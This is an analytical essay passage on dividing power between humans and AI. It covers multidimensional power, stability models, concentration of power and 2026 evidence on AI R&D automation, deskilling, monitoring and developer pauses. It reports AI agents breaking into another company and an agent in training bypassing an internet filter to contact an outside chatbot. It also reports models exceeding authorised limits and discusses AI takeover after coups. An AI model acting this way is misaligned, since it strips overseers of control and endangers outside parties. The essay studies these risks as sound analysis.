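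Making daily decisions is also different from having the power to change the rules. An AI might run a country's hospitals and power stations while humans kept the right to take those jobs back. Or humans might make every daily decision under rules that only an AI could amend. Counting decisions would suggest that humans had more power than the AI in the second case, though they could do little if the AI changed the rules to their disadvantage.

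### Three arrangements that nobody can rank

Here are three imaginary ways for humans and AIs to divide power. In the first, humans are absentee owners. They own most of the economy but leave AIs to run it and can seldom stop them. In the second, humans live on a reserve. They run their own communities on a little land, and AIs decide everything else. In the third, humans are veto holders. AIs own and run most things, but humans can block major decisions and rewrite the rules. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented for illustration.

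| Arrangement | Resources | Daily decisions | Veto | Power to revise the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee owners | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reserve | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Veto holders | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

To say which humans have the most power, someone has to decide how much each column matters. The next table gives the average score when one column gets half the weight and the other three split the rest equally.

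| What counts for half | Absentee owners | Reserve | Veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | **5.3** | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Daily decisions | 3.0 | **5.0** | 4.2 |
| Veto | 3.7 | 2.3 | **6.5** |
| Power to revise the rules | 4.0 | 2.3 | **6.2** |

Each arrangement comes first under some choice of weights. Oberman makes the same point about individuals. A rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage the other lacks. He ranks one position above another only if it is at least as good for every goal a person might have, and this leaves many pairs unranked. Still, humans who scored 9, 3, 9 and 8 would have more power than the veto holders under any weights.

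Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a society but disagree about whether humans still shared power with AIs. One might think shared power ended when AIs took over most of the economy, while the other might think it would last as long as humans could amend the constitution.

A weighted average also treats each kind of power as independent, but one often depends on another. A veto, for example, gives people little power if they lack the resources to find out what they are voting on. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation.

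### What extra dimensions do to stability

These connections affect how long an arrangement lasts. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of all resources, and humans also hold a veto that AIs cannot override. If humans' resources grow by 3% a year and AIs' by 10%, the human share falls to 12% after 30 years and 2% after 60. A veto that needed no resources could survive this decline. But if humans needed 5% of all resources to inspect AI systems and guard the equipment that enforced the veto, they would lose it after about 45 years. Until then, the arrangement would look stable to anyone who measured only the veto.

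With two variables, a system can also go round in circles. Let v be the fraction of important AI decisions that people check, and suppose that

dh/dt = r·h(1−h)(v−0.5)

dv/dt = r·v(1−v)(0.5−h).

The human share h grows when people check more than half of the decisions and shrinks when they check fewer. People worry and check more when their share is below a half, and get careless and check less when it is above. The system is in equilibrium when both variables are 0.5, but if it starts anywhere else between the extremes, it never settles there. If the human share starts at 0.5 with 80% of decisions checked, it rises to 0.8, falls to 0.2, and keeps cycling between those values forever. If r is 1 per year, each cycle takes a little under thirty years.

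An equation in h alone could not produce this cycle, because h could then move in only one direction from any given value. Here h is sometimes rising and sometimes falling when it passes 0.5. People who lived through a decline in h would see AI's share grow from 20% to 80% in about fourteen years, and might reasonably conclude that AI was taking over permanently. But small changes to the equations would make the swings either shrink toward the middle or grow until one side had almost no power, at which point an accident could eliminate that side.

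One kind of power can be divided between humans and AI while another goes entirely to one side. Mohseni's analysis of human control separates humans' share of resources, x, from their share of control over the AI, k. The AI's payoff changes linearly with k, so if it has all the bargaining power, it will prefer to give humans full control or none, and will stop partway only if humans would otherwise refuse the deal. In the earlier example, where human control had a 10% chance of changing what the AI did, an AI with an alignment just below about 0.17 would grant no control and one just above that level would grant full control, even if both left humans a similar share of resources.

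A power-sharing arrangement is stable only if it recovers from every kind of small disturbance, so each added dimension of power is another way it might fail. Dimensions can also support one another. If people reliably used their veto more when they lost resources, the veto could protect the resources it depends on.

### Which humans?

Dividing power between only two sides, humans and AI, is also too simple. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) replaces the two sides with four actors (people, the state, enterprises and AI) and divides power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. Its framework assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, but its main lesson, that humans are not a single actor, applies more widely. For example, if the human share of power stayed at 60% while ordinary people's part of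 it fell from 40 percentage points to 5, a single line from humans to AI would show no change.

The people who control AI might come to hold nearly all of the human share of power. Some writers call one route to this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of countries that depend on oil or minerals. As in gradual disempowerment, governments and companies would lose their financial reason to look after people, but the few who controlled the income from AI would gain power.

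Oil states show that the result can vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, and both had long-ruling autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell by about 94% in Oman but only about 59% in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences partly to the threats rulers face, since a ruler who fears revolt has reason to spend on the public. A ruler with loyal AI police would have less fear of revolt, and so less reason to spend on the public.

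Averages can hide this kind of split. In Mohseni's example, a small elite controls what AI depends on. When AI is half independent, an alignment of 0.77 is enough to make the average human better off than before AI, but it leaves the 95% of people outside the elite worse off. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni's model still applies, with the people who control the AI in its place. Alignment then measures how much those people care about everyone else.

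A few people might also take power suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, and that a small economic lead could become a large one if growth kept speeding up. Suppose each of two countries has an output of 100 divided by the number of years left before a certain date, and the leader's date comes one year earlier than its rival's. No economy could follow such a path all the way. When the leader has ten years left, it produces 10 and its rival 9.1. When it has one year left, it produces 100 and its rival 50. If both countries instead grew exponentially at the same steady rate, the leader's percentage advantage would never change.

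This can happen without AI disobeying anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because someone must still be able to monitor and govern its use. It also says that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment.

Adding a fourth state to the three-state model, rule by a few people who command AI, changes the odds. Suppose that in each decade a mixed arrangement has a 2% chance of becoming broad human control, a 5% chance of becoming AI rule and a 3% chance of becoming rule by a few. If all three outcomes are permanent, their final probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%. An analyst who counted any human rule as human control would report a 50% chance of success, though most of those successes would be oligarchies or dictatorships.

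Rule by a few might also be temporary. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the right to give orders from the likelihood that others will obey them. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that obedience still isn't guaranteed when AI agents carry out the orders, because it then depends on whoever designs and configures the agents. A dictator who replaced soldiers with robots would have to worry more about the loyalty of engineers.

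The army might also be disloyal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with seizing power and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could very easily take power for itself. The commenter grants that an AI handing power straight to the plotters would be some evidence that alignment was working. If half of the regimes created by such coups eventually lost power to AI and the other half returned it to the public, the final odds would be 35% for broad human control and 65% for AI rule.

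### Which AI?

"AI" may be many systems with different aims, and Bales suggests that humans might be able to ally with some of them against others. How much influence humans get from their share of power then depends on how the AIs divide the rest. Suppose that any coalition with more than half of all power gets its way. If humans have 10% and two rival AIs have 45% each, any two of the three parties have a majority, so humans are as useful an ally as either AI. If three AIs have 30% each, the same 10% gives humans no influence, because any two AIs have a majority without them and a single AI falls short even with them.

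Some minds might not belong to either side. A person might have their brain connected to an AI or copied into a computer. If the copy ran a thousand times faster than the original and had rewritten most of itself, one observer might count its power as human and another as AI. If such minds ruled the world, the two observers would put the same world at opposite ends of a scale from human to AI power.

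### In defence of the single line

People who prefer the single line can reasonably reply that what matters is who can override whom. If one side could easily override the other on everything, at any time, the other would hold its land, votes and veto only by permission. The reserve's high score for daily decisions would mean very little, because the AIs could take those decisions back tomorrow. Bales lends this view some support. He thinks AIs that were capable enough and controlled key military and economic systems would plausibly dominate humans even if they never used that power. Sparrow makes a similar argument about freedom.

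This reply identifies the two ends of the line but does not rank the cases between them. In those cases, each side can override the other on some matters but not on others, and may suffer losses by doing so. In a version of Bales's galactic case, humans have weapons that could do the AIs more harm than Earth's resources are worth, so the AIs could take Earth but would end up worse off. Each side might even be able to destroy what the other has but not use it, which is hard to describe as a division of power into shares.

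As AI became more capable, there would probably be fewer things it could not override, and the reply would get stronger. The reply also suggests weighting each kind of power by how much it helps humans avoid being overridden. The veto holders would then rank far above the people on the reserve, and the absentee owners' rank would depend on whether their wealth could buy protection that AIs could not remove.

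These weights measure security, and people may reasonably want other things too. Someone might prefer life on the reserve, where humans decide almost everything that affects their day, to a society where humans hold a veto but AIs make nearly all the decisions. But the reserve would last only as long as the AIs allowed it.

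## What can be observed today about who depends on whom?

The arguments about shared power depend on how much AI can do without people, how well people manage without AI, and whether people can stop an AI that worries them. No AI today decides which land or powers humans may keep, but we can already observe these three things in an early form. We have far more evidence on them than we did a year ago, though much of it comes from AI companies describing themselves.

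### How much AI can do without people

AI research is especially important here because an AI that could improve itself without help would no longer need its developers' skills. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development was done by Claude, its family of AI models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

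Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A rise this large is probably real, but other records or other raters might have given a different share.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This total includes time spent on useless experiments, so it is a poor measure of results. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

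METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

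The main evidence is a set of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster.

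Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But progress had only doubled. The staff may have exaggerated, but both figures could also be roughly right. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest. A 100-day project would then take about 54 days, 50 for the unaided half and 4 for the other, so the overall pace would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slow step at Anthropic. People keep some leverage over AI research as long as AI cannot do the slow steps without them.

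### Could the process feed itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. They multiply three numbers, which measure how strongly extra research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise AI capability, and a more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

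They put the first number at about 1. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to add about 15% to research productivity. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, over a period in which Claude's score rose by 16 points, which is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

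By this estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but that the effect of each point is growing. The newer survey suggests that the answer could change quickly. Its 12-fold gain was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5. By the same rough method, this doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

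In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, though unseen bottlenecks could still prevent it. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not make AI independent of people. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues assumes a fixed number of human researchers rather than zero. Progress could speed up every year in a laboratory that would still stop without its staff.

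### Chips, power and hands

People still build and repair the physical supply chain that AI depends on, and they can refuse to host its data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a company can often build elsewhere, so one town's refusal limits AI much less than a national refusal would.

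Robots could eventually take over the physical work. In a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog. On every task that at least one human team had completed the previous August, Claude was at least ten times faster. But a researcher had to plug the laptop into the robot and approve the commands, and the test left out some of the original tasks. Maintaining a power station would also require much more than writing software for one robot.

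Scientists use AI less for gathering data than for work they can do at a desk. ITHome's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* summarises an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' working time but accounted for 11.5% of their Claude sessions, while writing takes up 16% of their time and accounted for 32% of sessions. These figures show where people choose to use AI, which is only a rough guide to what AI could do.

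### How well people manage without AI

AI companies are themselves coming to depend on AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be about 40% slower without AI. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding them.

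Supervision depends on AI too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. People could not read everything that 30,000 agents do, so they rely on software to choose what they see.

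Outside these companies, the best-known evidence that AI can weaken human skill comes from two studies. Park and colleagues used both to calibrate their model of delegation. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the first, a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions, then took exams without it. They scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss.

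The exams covered what the students had just practised, so the students had probably learned less in the first place rather than forgotten something they once knew. The trial is therefore better evidence about how AI could stop a new generation from becoming skilled than about how experts lose their skills.

The second study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, did involve experts. It followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. About three months after AI arrived, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a relative fall of 21%. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload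 could explain part of the fall.

Neither study shows how long the effect lasts. Frigerio and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that existing experiments mostly cover short periods and do not establish lasting losses. They also describe experiments in which people learned when AI explained the issues and left the decision to them. When AI recommended an answer instead, people made better decisions at the time but learned less.

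Aviation has had much longer to adapt to automation. In a simulator study that Park and colleagues cite, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after years of flying with autopilots, although their motor skills held up well. Skill losses may therefore be worst in the thinking that people delegate completely, which is also the kind they would need to supervise an AI.

People can also come to depend on AI for their judgment. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of AI assistants mentioned earlier, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message, which the user apparently sent word for word. Conversations that carried a risk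 of distortion became more common over time, and users rated them higher than others.

One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would mean up to a thousand cases a day for a service with a million daily conversations. The ratings are more worrying, because developers who train an AI to please its users could make the problem worse. However, a transcript shows only a potential for harm, not whether the user would have sent a similar message without AI or regretted it later.

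### Whether people can still stop it

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. On July 20, it discovered that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face about a week earlier, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On August 7, it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

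The August restrictions freed up little computing power. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one dangerous model is a real safeguard, but it may hardly slow AI development as a whole.

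More pauses followed in September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026).

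These events are good evidence that a developer can stop an AI and accept the commercial cost. But the developer was making decisions about its own systems, which still depended on it for computers and electricity. OpenAI did not need an AI's consent and could resume when it chose. It would be much harder to stop an AI that society relied on, or one that could keep running on machines its developer did not control. Even today, a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

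Other developers did not all stop at the same time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. During those months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. According to The Next Web, Anthropic holds that a pause by one company would only change who leads, so several companies in several countries would have to pause together and verify that the others had paused. The pauses of 2026 did not test whether companies could coordinate and verify a pause in this way.

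### Which quantities are moving?

AI is doing more of its own development, and its developers rely on it more. The evidence on human skill is weaker because it comes mostly from short studies rather than measurements repeated over many years. Some of the most important quantities have no good measurement.

| Quantity | Evidence so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's independence | Claude's share of work led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | How much AI could produce if people stopped helping |
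| Human skill without AI | Losses of 17% and 21% in two short studies | Whether skills recover, and how quickly |
| Human supervision | About 50 cases a week reach a person at Anthropic | How many serious problems the automated review misses |
| Ability to stop AI | Several pauses by developers | Whether people could stop an AI that they relied on or that resisted |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. Unlike benchmark scores, these measures would show whether oversight was keeping up.

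The share of work that AI does is a particularly poor guide to θ, the AI's independence in Mohseni's bargaining model. Suppose that developing a new AI takes ten essential steps, and AI can do nine of them without help. It has automated 90% of the steps, but θ is 0 because it couldn't finish a new AI if people stopped working. Once it learned the last step, θ could jump to 1. Human leverage can therefore stay almost intact for years while automation rises rapidly, then disappear after a small further rise.

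The trend could also level off before that point. The last steps may be the hardest to automate, and people may choose to keep doing some of them themselves. Even if AI learned all ten steps, people might still control the chips and electricity it needed.

A laboratory could measure θ for a single project by having AI agents work on it for a month without human help and comparing the results with those of a similar project that involved people. Hospitals could test the opposite dependence, that of doctors on AI, by having doctors work without it for a few weeks each year and recording how well they did. Neither test would show how a superintelligence would behave, but repeating both each year would give people some warning if they were losing leverage.
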